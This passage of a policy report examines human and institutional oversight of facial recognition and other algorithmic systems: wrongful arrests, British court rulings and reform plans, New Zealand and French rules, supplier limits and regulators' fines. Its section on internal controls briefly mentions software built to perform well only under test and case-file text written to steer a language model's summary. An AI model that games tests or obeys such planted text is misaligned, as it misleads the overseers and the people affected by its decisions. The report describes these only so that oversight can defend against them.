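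The principles can conflict. Rotating auditors makes them more independent but gives them less time to learn how a system works. The EU's rule requires two people to verify a match. Laux observes that a pair can guard against bad motives but is almost always too small to gain much from pooling judgements, and he suggests adding a third person. A third operator would be of limited use to a police force if the same lookalike fooled all three.

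Laux's proposal is theoretical, and Laux describes its effects on competence as uncertain. Its main advantage over Green's is that it does not depend on the tests being right. If an agency passes its tests and its staff later become careless, an appeal or an audit could still expose the problem. *From human in the loop to institutional oversight* extends the case for institutional oversight to courts, on the ground that judges should not bear sole responsibility for supervising judicial AI.

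### Leaving the reviewer out

Laux notes that automation has replaced much manual flying because it is safer, and that some aircraft can override the pilot. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed a similar limit on human intervention in the AI Act, under which overseers would not interfere with a system if doing so would increase the risks or make it perform worse. The final Article 14 does not include this exception.

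Agencies often buy software because it makes better predictions than their staff, and then ask the same staff to correct it. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a face-matching system's answers did worse than the system would have done alone.

Green accepts that this can justify automation, but only where the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should also decide alone by default, and use the algorithm only if rigorous research shows that it helps them.

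A good average can hide serious errors, however, as the racial disparity in the Cognitec software's false matches showed. A system that does well in tests can also do worse on blurred police footage. Supporters of automation can reply that a human reviewer would not have noticed the disparity either. Finding it required a laboratory test, and people could still run such tests if the reviewer were removed.

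Deployers already leave most outputs unreviewed. London's cameras scanned three million faces and matched about 2,000 to the watchlist, and no human checked the rest. Few people would want an officer to check them, because that would intrude more on the people scanned with almost no benefit to them. The argument for automation is much weaker when the output could lead to an arrest, because deciding whether to arrest someone requires discretion.

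### A live alert on the street

An officer has a few seconds to compare a passer-by with a photograph. The officer has the power to let the person go but little information to go on, and the hope of making an arrest may conflict with the job of questioning the software's result.

Asking the officer to look harder is therefore unlikely to help much. A short conversation gives the officer new evidence, and such conversations cleared most of the people wrongly flagged in London. Oversight should increase as the officer's next step becomes more intrusive. Resemblance may be enough to justify a question, but someone who produces valid identification should not have to give fingerprints merely because the software matched them to someone else.

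Green would ban this use, but a police force could borrow the idea of testing its officers before deployment. It could put volunteers on the watchlist, send lookalikes past the camera, and record what officers do. Even a perfect result would not satisfy supporters of a ban, because the camera would still have scanned everyone else who passed it.

### A retrospective match before an arrest

The case for careful human review is strongest here because the harm can be severe, there is usually time to investigate, and the investigator can find evidence that the software didn't have.

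Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit after a face recognition system suggested him as a possible match, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although footage showed the suspect was not pregnant. The federation counted at least nine such documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. An April headline in the ACLU's *News & Commentary about Face Recognition Technology* put the number at more than a dozen.

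Anyone who watched the footage and then met Woodruff could have seen that her arrest was a mistake, without a difficult comparison of two faces. In terms of the four conditions, the information was available but somebody failed to use it. Requiring an investigator to record evidence for and against the match might fix that, but requiring a second operator to compare the photographs would not.

Reviewing only a sample of arrests is not appropriate here, because a wrongful arrest is serious and there are few enough arrests to review each one. The case for automation does not apply either. People still disagree about whether police may use the tool before they have shown that these checks work. The ACLU of Maine notes that police departments promise to verify matches by other means but have not always done so, which is a reason to ask for proof.

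### Millions of messages that nobody can read

Suppose an agency collects five million messages a day, by interception or web scraping, and a language model summarises them for analysts. A person reading one message every ten seconds would get through 2,700 in a working day, so the agency would need about 1,850 people to read everything.

An analyst can catch a false statement in a summary if the summary links to the original messages. An important omission is harder to catch because the summary gives no sign of it, and a missed alert from a live camera is hard to catch for the same reason.

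Requiring a person to decide before every adverse action still works if the requirement applies to the action and not to the model's summary. Before the agency questions someone, puts them on a watchlist or refuses them a visa, an analyst would read the original messages, with enough of the conversation to recognise a joke or a quotation. Otherwise the analyst would be approving the model's account of evidence they hadn't seen.

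The agency can check for omissions by sampling the messages that the model left out. If one in every 1,000 of these was important, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one important message. One reader could check that sample in about a day. The agency could also plant messages with known contents before deployment and measure how many the model reports correctly. A second model could compare every summary with its source, though it might make the same mistakes as the first. Laux expects some overseers to need AI tools and wants deployers to disclose their use.

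More human oversight here means more strangers read private messages. Gaube and colleagues raise a similar concern about people overseeing patients' exchanges with AI systems in healthcare. An agency could limit the intrusion by removing names from the sample, but some messages would still identify their authors.

The argument for a ban is also strongest in this case. The labour of reading messages has long limited mass surveillance, and a good summariser removes that limit. An accurate model, with careful analysts reviewing its output, would make it easier to monitor a whole population, so someone outside the agency has to decide whether the agency may collect the messages at all. The public approval that Green proposes would be difficult to get for a secret programme. A court or parliamentary committee could decide in private, but without the public scrutiny that Green wants.

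### Where the positions agree

Everyone except those who would ban the technology has reason to accept that police should not arrest someone on a match alone. Green's tests, Laux's audits and risk-based sampling all require the deployer to know how often its system and its staff are wrong. The case for automation requires this too, because a deployer cannot know that its reviewers make matters worse until it has measured their performance. Supporters of a ban also ask for transparency in the meantime. EFF and its allies, for example, want Homeland Security to shut down Mobile Fortify, publish its privacy analyses and clarify its policy on face recognition.

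The main practical disagreement is over what a deployer should do while it lacks this evidence. Basu's view allows a police force to carry on as long as an officer makes the final decision. Green would ban police facial recognition whatever the tests showed, and would make agencies wait for this evidence before using other high-stakes algorithms. Even if the police only had to wait for evidence, a force that already runs thousands of searches a year and has never tested its operators would have to suspend the searches until it had tested them.

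## Which governance arrangements are proposed?

Governance arrangements for these systems differ mainly in who can refuse or stop a use, and when. In Britain, the police have mostly held that power, and courts have asked afterwards whether the police's own rules were clear enough.

### Bridges and the British patchwork

Between May 2017 and April 2019, South Wales Police used live facial recognition at about 50 public events and scanned perhaps 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras twice, once in Cardiff city centre and once at a defence exhibition. He was not on a watchlist. He sued with the backing of the advocacy group Liberty and lost in 2019. A year later he won on three of his five grounds of appeal, according to the press summary of the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020).

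The most important ground concerned the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. Police may interfere with that right only "in accordance with the law", which requires rules clear enough to limit what individual officers can do. The judges found no clear guidance on whom police could put on a watchlist or where they could use the cameras. South Wales Police's watchlists had included people "of possible interest" for intelligence purposes, which could describe almost anyone.

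The force had also assumed in its data protection impact assessment that the cameras did not infringe the right to private life. And it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. Its equality duty required those steps even though the judges saw no clear evidence of bias.

Bridges lost on proportionality. The court weighed the benefits of the whole programme against the effect on him alone, which it considered minor. That comparison favours the police, because half a million other faces had also passed the cameras.

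In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*, the judges accepted that a force's own policies can count as "law" if the force publishes them. A force could therefore fix the main defect by writing clearer rules. Forces then added a patchwork of local policies to common law powers and data protection, human rights and equality legislation, a mixture described in techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use*. By June 2026, 13 of 43 forces had used live facial recognition, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*.

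The Metropolitan Police's policy, rewritten in September 2024, allows cameras in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect major events and important sites, and where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person is likely to be. Senior officers authorise each deployment after assessing whether it is proportionate, including whether it might deter people from protesting. Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy. Officers had stopped Thompson after the software falsely matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist.

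In April 2026 the High Court upheld the policy. The judges called this chain of command "a far cry" from one officer's hunch, according to the summary of *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). On the day of the ruling, Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the claimants planned to appeal.

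Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, points to questions that the ruling left open because the claimants' challenge was narrow. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the force had breached its equality duty. The judges refused to admit expert reports on the cameras' reach and effectiveness because these had no bearing on whether the policy was clear. A force with a clear policy could therefore pass this test even if its officers accepted every false alert.

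### The government's plan of November 2026

In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, the UK Home Office promises a statute that would give police and other public bodies specific powers and obligations. The statute would also create one independent oversight body to take over and expand the work of the existing bodies. According to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), the framework would apply in England and Wales to bodies that use biometrics for law enforcement or certain safeguarding work.

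The new body would advise on standards, monitor compliance and scrutinise emerging technologies. The Home Office says the body could seek a court injunction in "extreme cases" to stop a force from using a technology. A judge would therefore make the final decision, and the force could presumably keep using the technology until then. An injunction is a strong remedy because anyone who defies it risks punishment for contempt of court. But the regulator would probably use the power rarely, because it would have to prepare a court case each time.

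The statute would allow facial recognition only when its use is proportionate and "intelligence led". The Home Office explains that this means officers believe wanted people could be in the area. With more than 17,000 people on a watchlist, London officers could believe this about almost any busy street. Unless the bill is stricter than the announcement, this test may be less strict than parts of the policy the High Court has just upheld.

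The government would also require independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. It says a new algorithm for retrospective searches has passed such tests and will be available to police forces in 2027. The bias in the current software grew sharply as the threshold was lowered, so a test result is of limited use unless someone outside the force also controls the threshold.

Two codes of practice would supply the detail, one binding the police and one for businesses, including shops, that use facial recognition against crime. The government would write the police code in consultation with the new regulator.

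William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the plan but finds it thin. His post had itself been empty for almost a year before he took it up in November 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), issued on 17 November, he asked:

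- which oversight mechanisms will be in the statute, and which only in the code
- how the law will measure necessity and proportionality
- who will decide whether a particular technology works and is acceptable
- what "meaningful oversight" will involve in practice
- how national technical and operational standards will emerge
- how anyone will enforce the rules on businesses
- whether the new body will have enough resources

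The first question matters because ministers can usually revise a code more easily than a statute. Webster also asks how far the body's audit powers will extend. Without the power to enter control rooms, a regulator that can go to court would still depend on police forces to report their own breaches.

The King's Speech in May 2026 confirmed that the framework would be part of the Police Reform Bill, Computer Weekly reports. In mid-November, Webster was still waiting for the government to lay the bill before Parliament. On 25 November, the Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology and the governance needed to keep its use proportionate (*New inquiry*, 2026). The deadline for evidence is 3 February 2027. Meanwhile, the government is spending £11 million to triple the number of camera vans, so police forces will have many more of them before the framework becomes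 law.

### What critics of the British plan want

Twelve groups, including Liberty and Big Brother Watch, jointly propose that police get approval from a judge or an independent administrative authority before each live deployment of cameras. Police would have to justify expecting a particular person at that place and show that they had exhausted other ways of finding that person. They could not use the cameras at schools, places of worship, health centres, polling stations or protests. Forces would have to publish how many matches were wrong and what followed.

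This resembles authorisation under the EU AI Act, which Liberty names as its inspiration in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*. It would end the routine scanning of crime hotspots, since police rarely know that a given person will pass through them. Whether that is a flaw depends on how one weighs the arrests against the interests of the people scanned.

Oswald, McCartney and colleagues (2026), in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement*, sort uses into low, medium and high risk. Only high-risk uses would need prior approval, which would require both permission from an independent regulator and technology that had already been certified. Certification would address problems that a judge reviewing a single deployment would miss. Police used the Cognitec software for years before anyone published a measurement of its racial bias. A regulator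 with the power to withhold a certificate could have demanded that measurement before deployment.

Gikay (2026), another academic who answered the consultation, applies the same idea to databases. Police would need authorisation to search photographs they do not hold, and the level of authorisation would rise with the risk. The government had asked whether police should be able to search passport and driving licence pictures. Such a search would expose most adults to the chance of a false match, including people who have never had contact with the police. Gikay also proposes a single place for affected people to complain and seek redress, so that they would not have to work out which of several regulators is responsible.

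There is less agreement on whom the rules should bind. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wants them to cover every public body that enforces the law, including councils, the tax authority and the benefits department. It also wants them to cover tools that profile people as well as tools that identify them. This would include some fraud-scoring systems that a law about cameras would not cover. Page, in *Two Cameras, Two Rules*, argues that shops and police should meet the same standards, because a passer-by scanned by either faces much the same intrusion. The government's separate code for businesses could achieve this, but only if someone enforces it.

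Critics also disagree with ministers about how the regulator should fit with data protection law and how independent it should be of government. In the *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the ICO, which regulates data protection, insists that data protection law stay central. A regulator funded by the Home Office would have to take police forces to court over technology that the Home Office buys for them. Scotland offers a more independent model. The Scottish Parliament nominates the country's biometrics commissioner, funds the office and receives its reports, as the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Home Office consultation 2025 new legal framework for biometrics and forensics* explains.

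### New Zealand: conditions on a supermarket trial

New Zealand has a practical example of conditions on private use. Foodstuffs North Island, a supermarket company, ran live facial recognition in 25 stores from February to September 2024. The country's privacy commissioner monitored the trial and published an inquiry report in June 2025.

Watchlists were limited to people who had behaved in seriously harmful ways, especially violently. Stores could not add anyone under 18 or share their watchlists with one another, and the system deleted unmatched faces almost immediately. Two trained staff members had to confirm each match before anyone acted on it. During the trial, the company raised the match threshold from 90% to 92.5%.

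The system scanned faces 225,972,004 times, including repeat scans of the same shoppers, and raised 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 of these, or 69%. The other 534 may include correct matches that staff rejected or did not check in time. Confirmation by two people also does not prove that a match was right. In Rotorua, staff mistook a customer, Te Ani Solomon, for a banned thief, and the company blamed human error.

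An evaluation that compared the trial stores with others estimated that the cameras cut seriously harmful behaviour by 16%. The commissioner concluded that the trial complied with privacy law, but wanted improvements before the company made the system permanent or extended it. One worry was that the software had not been developed for New Zealand's population, so it might misidentify Māori and Pacific people more often.

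The commissioner turned this approach into general rules by issuing the Biometric Processing Privacy Code in 2025. The Code has applied to new systems since November 2025 and to existing ones since August 2026. An organisation must be able to show that its system is effective, that a less intrusive method would not be enough, and that the benefits are proportionate to the loss of privacy. If it doesn't yet know whether the system works, it can run a time-limited trial.

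A New Zealand shop doesn't need permission to start using a surveillance system. It assesses its own case, and the commissioner can later issue a compliance notice. This takes fewer resources than authorising every camera, but it relies on the commissioner hearing about bad systems. A regulator watched the supermarket trial from the first day, but few corner shops will be monitored from the start.

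### France: an alert that may only draw attention

A French law of May 2023, passed for the Paris Olympics, allowed algorithms to analyse camera footage at large sporting, recreational and cultural events. It limited the software to detecting situations on a fixed list, such as an abandoned bag, a fire, a crowd surge or someone entering a closed area. It also barred the software from using facial recognition or any other biometric identification.

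An alert could only draw an operator's attention to the scene. It could not by itself justify a prosecution or a decision about any individual. The operator then looked at the live picture and decided whether to send someone. This check is easier than comparing faces, because an operator can usually see whether a corridor is on fire, but looking longer at a face does not help distinguish a lookalike from the person sought.

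Each use needed permission from the central government's local representative, the prefect of the département (roughly a county) or, in Paris, the prefect of police. The prefect could withdraw permission at any time, and France's Constitutional Council added that the prefect must do so as soon as the legal conditions are no longer met. The prefect is independent of the transport company that runs the cameras, but not of the government that wants security at the event.

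A committee chaired by Christian Vigouroux, a senior judge, evaluated the experiment and reported in January 2025. Results varied with the task, the site and the position of the cameras. The software was fairly good at detecting people in closed areas but poor at counting dense crowds. Of 270 alerts about abandoned objects on the national railway, 62% were false and only 21 were useful. The remaining 80 or so were technically correct but led to nothing, perhaps because the bag's owner was standing nearby, and a count of false alerts alone would leave out the effort wasted on them.

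The law expired on 31 March 2025. Parliament voted to extend the experiment through a bill on transport security, but the Constitutional Council struck out the extension because it had too little to do with the bill's subject. The government then included a revival of the experiment in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. With an expiry date, the experiment ends unless its supporters assemble a majority again, whereas opponents of a British camera van have to find grounds to sue. Legislators have an evaluation in front of them when they vote again, but they may not heed it.

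| Arrangement | Who can refuse or stop a use | When |
|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police policy | Senior officers | Before each deployment |
| British plan of November 2026 | A court, at the regulator's request | After a force fails to comply |
| Joint proposal of the twelve groups | A judge or independent authority | Before each live deployment |
| Oswald and colleagues | Independent regulator | Before high-risk uses |
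| New Zealand's code | The organisation, then the privacy commissioner | Before use, then after a breach |
| France's Olympic law | The prefect; Parliament by not renewing | Before and during each use; at expiry |

### Controls inside the organisation

Whoever has the power to refuse needs to know how well the reviewers perform, and most of that information comes from the deployer. Five internal controls recur in proposals and work best together.

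A deployer can first have reviewers log their reasons for both acceptances and rejections. Uber lost in court in Amsterdam largely because it lacked such records. But reviewers can easily fake reasons. If they can pick "faces match" from a menu, the log will soon hold thousands of identical entries, so an auditor should compare a sample of entries with the underlying files.

Test cases with known answers, planted in the reviewer's ordinary queue, are harder to fake. The software has to intercept any planted error that a reviewer accepts, so that it doesn't harm a real person. A police force could use the test results to decide when to suspend searches, instead of relying on anyone's confidence in the staff. Suppose it expects operators to catch 80% of false matches, and suspends searches if they catch fewer than 40 out of 60 planted ones. Operators who do catch 80% would fail about one round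 in 200 by chance, while those who catch only half would pass about one in 150.

Planting errors may also improve reviewers' work, because people miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare. If one in 200 real alerts is false, adding ten planted errors to every 200 alerts would raise the share of false alerts to about one in 20, which might keep reviewers more attentive. It might also make them reject more correct matches, so the queue should include planted correct matches too.

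Override statistics become informative once the deployer has these results. Let c be the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, and r the share of planted correct outputs that they wrongly reject. Then:

Share of the system's outputs that are wrong = (override rate − r) ÷ (c − r)

The two hypothetical agencies described earlier both had an override rate of 5%. At Agency A, reviewers caught 80% of errors and wrongly changed 1% of correct scores, so about 5% of its scores were wrong. At Agency B, reviewers caught 20% of errors and wrongly changed 1.2% of correct scores, so about 20% of its scores were wrong. The calculation works only if the planted cases are as hard as the real ones. Easier cases would inflate c, the share of errors caught, and make the system look more accurate than it is.

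Caps on caseload are meant to give reviewers enough time for each case. At 20 minutes a claim, the benefits officer described earlier could review only about 22 of the day's 200 flags. The agency would then have to hire people, raise the software's threshold or let the queue grow. A cap protects claimants only if their payments continue until somebody has reviewed the flag. For a warning of domestic violence, the safer default is to act on the flag before review, so police should keep protection in place until an officer has reviewed the case. The experimental support for caps is modest, since extra time made no clear difference to how people handled the system's errors in Hua and colleagues' experiment.

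Finally, a deployer has to protect the oversight process from people who want a particular result. Managers may discourage overrides, as some did in Poland's employment service. Reviewers may learn to spot the test cases and check the rest less carefully. A supplier could build software that performs well only under test, as Volkswagen did for diesel emissions. Where a language model summarises a case file, a document in the file may contain text written to steer the summary, and a reviewer who reads only the summary will not notice. Sensible defences include logs that staff can add to but not edit, test cases chosen by someone outside the team, and access to the original documents. Reviewers also need to be able to report problems to someone above their manager without losing their job.

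None of these controls gives anyone outside the organisation a veto. A chief constable who receives a bad test result can still keep using the system, unless a regulator also sees the result.

### Conditions set by suppliers

A supplier can also refuse, by writing limits into its contract and withdrawing its product if the customer breaks them. In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing vast numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that a review had found evidence supporting parts of the report and that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence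 ministry.

No regulator had acted, and the people whose calls the unit recorded could not vote in the country recording them. In such a case, the supplier may be the only one able to refuse. But Microsoft did not discover the problem itself. It had promised customers not to look at their content, so its review relied on its own business records, and an earlier review had found no breach. Its refusal also had limited effect. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data off Microsoft's servers and planned to use Amazon's instead.

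Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that may endanger national security.

The courts have split over the designation. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026). The ruling still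 stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

The case for letting suppliers limit how customers use their models starts with gaps in the law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in February 2026 that American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Legislators wrote those rules when nobody could read so much data. On this view, a promise to use a model only for lawful purposes offers little protection until legislators update the law. Suppliers also know better than most customers where their products fail. A supplier that states its terms openly asks for no more than any other seller, since the customer can go elsewhere.

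The government argues that elected officials should make defence policy, because voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not the head of a software company. A supplier that can forbid a lawful operation is making that policy without having been elected, and the next supplier might set limits the public would find absurd. The government also argues that commanders need to know a system will keep working, and that a company able to alter or withdraw its model during an operation has a kind of control that a rifle maker does not.

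The argument about democracy is a good reason not to give a supplier the last word, but it does not show that government should buy without conditions. Elected authorities can reject a supplier's terms and choose another product, and they can pass a law that settles what surveillance is allowed. The argument is a much weaker reason to punish a company for proposing terms. The worry about reliability is more practical, and the parties could address much of it by agreeing on the limits before the contract starts and requiring notice before any withdrawal.

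Supplier limits are also a fragile safeguard for the public. They last only as long as the company's policy does, a competitor can weaken them by offering looser terms, and people under surveillance usually cannot enforce a contract between the supplier and the deployer. The limits are weaker still when a police force downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, because the developer cannot see how the force uses the model or switch it off.

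## What have regulators and courts done when oversight failed?

Regulators have fined deployers and ordered some to switch systems off. Courts have ended whole programmes, and an American judge has excluded evidence in a murder case. Few of these decisions depended on whether a human check worked. More often the deployer lost because it had no legal basis for what it did or had kept its method secret.

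### Fines under the AI Act

Under Article 99 of the EU AI Act, a deployer that breaches its duties under Article 26, for example by failing to assign a competent overseer, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower figure, so an employer with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. The maximum for breaking the ban on live identification by police is €35 million or 7% of turnover.

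Police forces and benefits agencies have no turnover from which to calculate a fine, and the AI Act, like the GDPR, lets each country decide whether and how far its authorities can fine public bodies. Germany exempts most public authorities from data protection fines, while the Netherlands and Sweden do not. If countries handle the AI Act in the same way, a Dutch benefits agency could be fined millions for a breach that would carry no fine in Germany.

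Article 99 does not include the fundamental rights impact assessment among the duties whose breach carries a maximum penalty of €15 million, but countries can still penalise a deployer that skips it.

The penalty rules have applied since August 2025, so an authority could already fine someone for illegal live identification. Most of the deployer duties start on 2 December 2027, so nobody can breach them yet. When authorities set a fine, they must consider how many people the breach affected, whether the deployer was negligent and what it did to limit the harm. A deployer that had measured its reviewers' catch rate would at least have evidence on the last two points.

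### Fines under data protection law

In June 2021 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, imposed a €2.6 million fine on Foodinho, a delivery firm owned by the Spanish company Glovo. Foodinho's software scored about 19,000 riders and used the scores to decide who could book shifts first, so a rider with a low score could lose work. The Garante found that riders had no proper way to reach a person who could reconsider a decision, and that Foodinho had not explained the system adequately or made sure the scores were accurate. It ordered the company to correct all of this, including by letting riders contest decisions.

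A second investigation followed the death of a Foodinho rider in a road accident in Florence in October 2022. After he died, the platform sent him an automatic message saying it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms. In November 2024 the Garante fined the company another €5 million, in a decision that concerned more than 35,000 riders. It again found that riders could not properly obtain human intervention, and this time it also banned the face scans that Foodinho used to check riders' identities.

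These fines are the clearest examples of penalties for missing human review. Like the Uber judgments in Amsterdam, they concern people who lost work through an app. The second fine suggests that the first did not change enough. A regulator that orders a company to provide human review has to check afterward whether riders can reach a human reviewer.

In February 2021 the Swedish data protection authority fined the police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, for a failure of institutional oversight. Some officers had used Clearview AI, an app that searches billions of photographs copied from the web, without their employer's approval. The police had neither controlled their staff's use of the app nor assessed its effect on privacy, and the decision did not depend on whether the matches were correct. The authority also ordered the police to train their staff and to try to get Clearview to erase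 the images.

In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority announced a €2.75 million fine against the Dutch tax authority on other grounds. The tax authority had kept records of 1.4 million people's dual nationality, which it should have deleted in January 2014. It had also used nationality as a factor in the risk model that selected childcare benefit claims for checking. The regulator found this unlawful and discriminatory.

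Staff checked the high-scoring claims, but *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reported that they were not told why a claim had scored highly, so they could not have seen that nationality had raised the score. This was a serious oversight failure, but the fine was not based on it.

The regulator issued a second fine, of €3.7 million, in April 2022 over a fraud blacklist that had included more than 270,000 people, many of whom did not know they were on it. The regulator found that the tax authority had no legal basis for the list and that many entries were wrong or out of date. The authority had already switched the list off in February 2020.

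None of the money from these fines went to the families, but the Dutch government separately promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had wronged. The tax authority had made some parents repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

In December 2023, the French regulator fined Amazon €32 million over its French warehouses, where handheld scanners logged workers' idle time. Amazon contested the decision. The regulator objected mainly to how closely Amazon watched its staff. Better human review of the data would not have addressed that objection, because the scanners would still have logged workers' idle time.

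### Orders to stop using a system

In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. From 2012 to 2020, the company used cameras in hundreds of shops to look for people it suspected of theft. Staff acting on false alerts followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. According to the FTC, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

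Most of the FTC's allegations concern oversight. The agency says Rite Aid did not test the software's accuracy before using it and let staff add poor-quality photographs to the watchlist. It also says Rite Aid did not train employees properly or warn them adequately that alerts could be wrong. Later software let staff report bad matches, and company policy required them to, but according to the FTC, Rite Aid did not make sure they did or track how many alerts were false.

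In one five-day period, a single watchlist photograph set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops. A shop assistant who received one of those alerts saw only a possible thief. Nobody was responsible for reviewing the alerts from all the shops together, though anyone at head office who did so would have known that one person could not be in so many places.

The order required Rite Aid to delete the photographs and any algorithms it had built from them. To use such a system again after the ban, the company would have to test it, train staff, investigate complaints, and shut the system down if it could not control the risks. Rite Aid settled but disputed the allegations, saying they concerned a pilot it had ended more than three years earlier. It paid no fine. The company was already in bankruptcy, and it closed its last shops in 2025, three years before the ban was due to end.

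In December 2024 the FTC alleged that IntelliVision, a provider of facial recognition software, lacked adequate evidence for its claim that the software was free of racial and gender bias. The settlement restricts what the company may claim about its software but does not stop anyone from using it.

In February 2024 Britain's ICO also ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record when employees came to work. More than 2,000 people at 38 sites were affected. The ICO found that the company had not shown why it needed biometrics when staff could use ID cards, a finding that did not depend on how accurate the scans were. Under the government's plan for a new biometrics regulator, that body would have to ask a court for an injunction.

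### Damages and settlements

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. A facial recognition search had matched a still from the shop's camera to his old driving licence photograph. A security contractor who had seen the footage but had not witnessed the theft then picked him from a police photo line-up.

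The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed in his lawsuit, says that the still was grainy and badly lit and that the suspect was not looking at the camera. It also quotes James Craig, Detroit's former police chief, who estimated that the technology used alone would misidentify people "96 percent of the time". His figure was a rough remark rather than a measurement, but if it was anywhere near right, even good reviewers could not have made the matches safe to rely on. Reviewers who kept 95% of the right matches and rejected 80% of the wrong ones would still have passed on about five wrong leads for every right one.

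The city settled in June 2024, paying Williams $300,000 and accepting new rules. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a match alone, or on a match followed only by a photo line-up. Before they hold a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's weaknesses and to audit every case since 2017 in which police used a match to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

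The settlement deals directly with a failed human check, but it set no precedent because no judge ruled on whether the arrest violated the Constitution.

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He is suing the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution, and a judge in Kentucky has begun to consider the case.

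On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. He held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", ID Tech reports. He also refused to grant Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage, which would protect him from paying damages unless he had violated an already clearly established right. Kilmer had argued that Osorio had not shown such a violation.

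Meredith saw "good reason" to think that Kilmer would not have got a warrant if he had fully explained how he had identified Osorio. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. The judge was deciding only whether the case could continue. Courts assume at that stage that the plaintiff's account is true, so Kilmer can still win on the facts. The ruling also does not bind other judges, because it came from a trial court.

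Richard Dillon made similar allegations in a lawsuit he filed in Florida in June 2026. Police had arrested him for allegedly trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. He told them that he had been more than 300 miles away, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, but they relied on a match between his photograph and an image of the suspect. *Florida law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect* (Waagmeester, 2026) reports that police matched the images in 2023 and arrested him eight months later. The authorities cleared him before he sued.

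The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the detective knew of several facts that pointed away from Dillon and left them out of the warrant application:

- the search had used a low-quality image
- a licence plate database indicated that Dillon's vehicles were not in the county around that time
- the suspect was supposedly a "regular" at the restaurant, but Dillon lived in Fort Myers, on the other side of the state
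- Dillon had distinctive physical features that the suspect lacked

No court has yet tested these claims. If they are true, the detective's own enquiries had already given him reasons to doubt the match, so he did not need to be better at comparing faces. The warrant judge was supposed to be a further check on the arrest, but could not weigh facts that the application left out.

The city of Fargo, North Dakota, also faces a lawsuit over an arrest linked to a facial recognition match, ID Tech reports.

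### Excluding evidence

A court can also respond to poor oversight by excluding evidence that police found. The main example is the murder prosecution of Qeyeon Tolbert in Cleveland, Ohio, where the parties dispute how a detective described a match to a judge.

In February 2024 a street camera recorded a man shooting another man in the back. The picture was too poor to identify the gunman, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025). Six days later, detectives watching live cameras saw someone with a similar build, hairstyle and walk leave a building near the scene and go to a shop. They sent stills from the shop's camera to a regional intelligence centre, which searched for the face with Clearview AI. The search returned eight photographs, including two of Tolbert.

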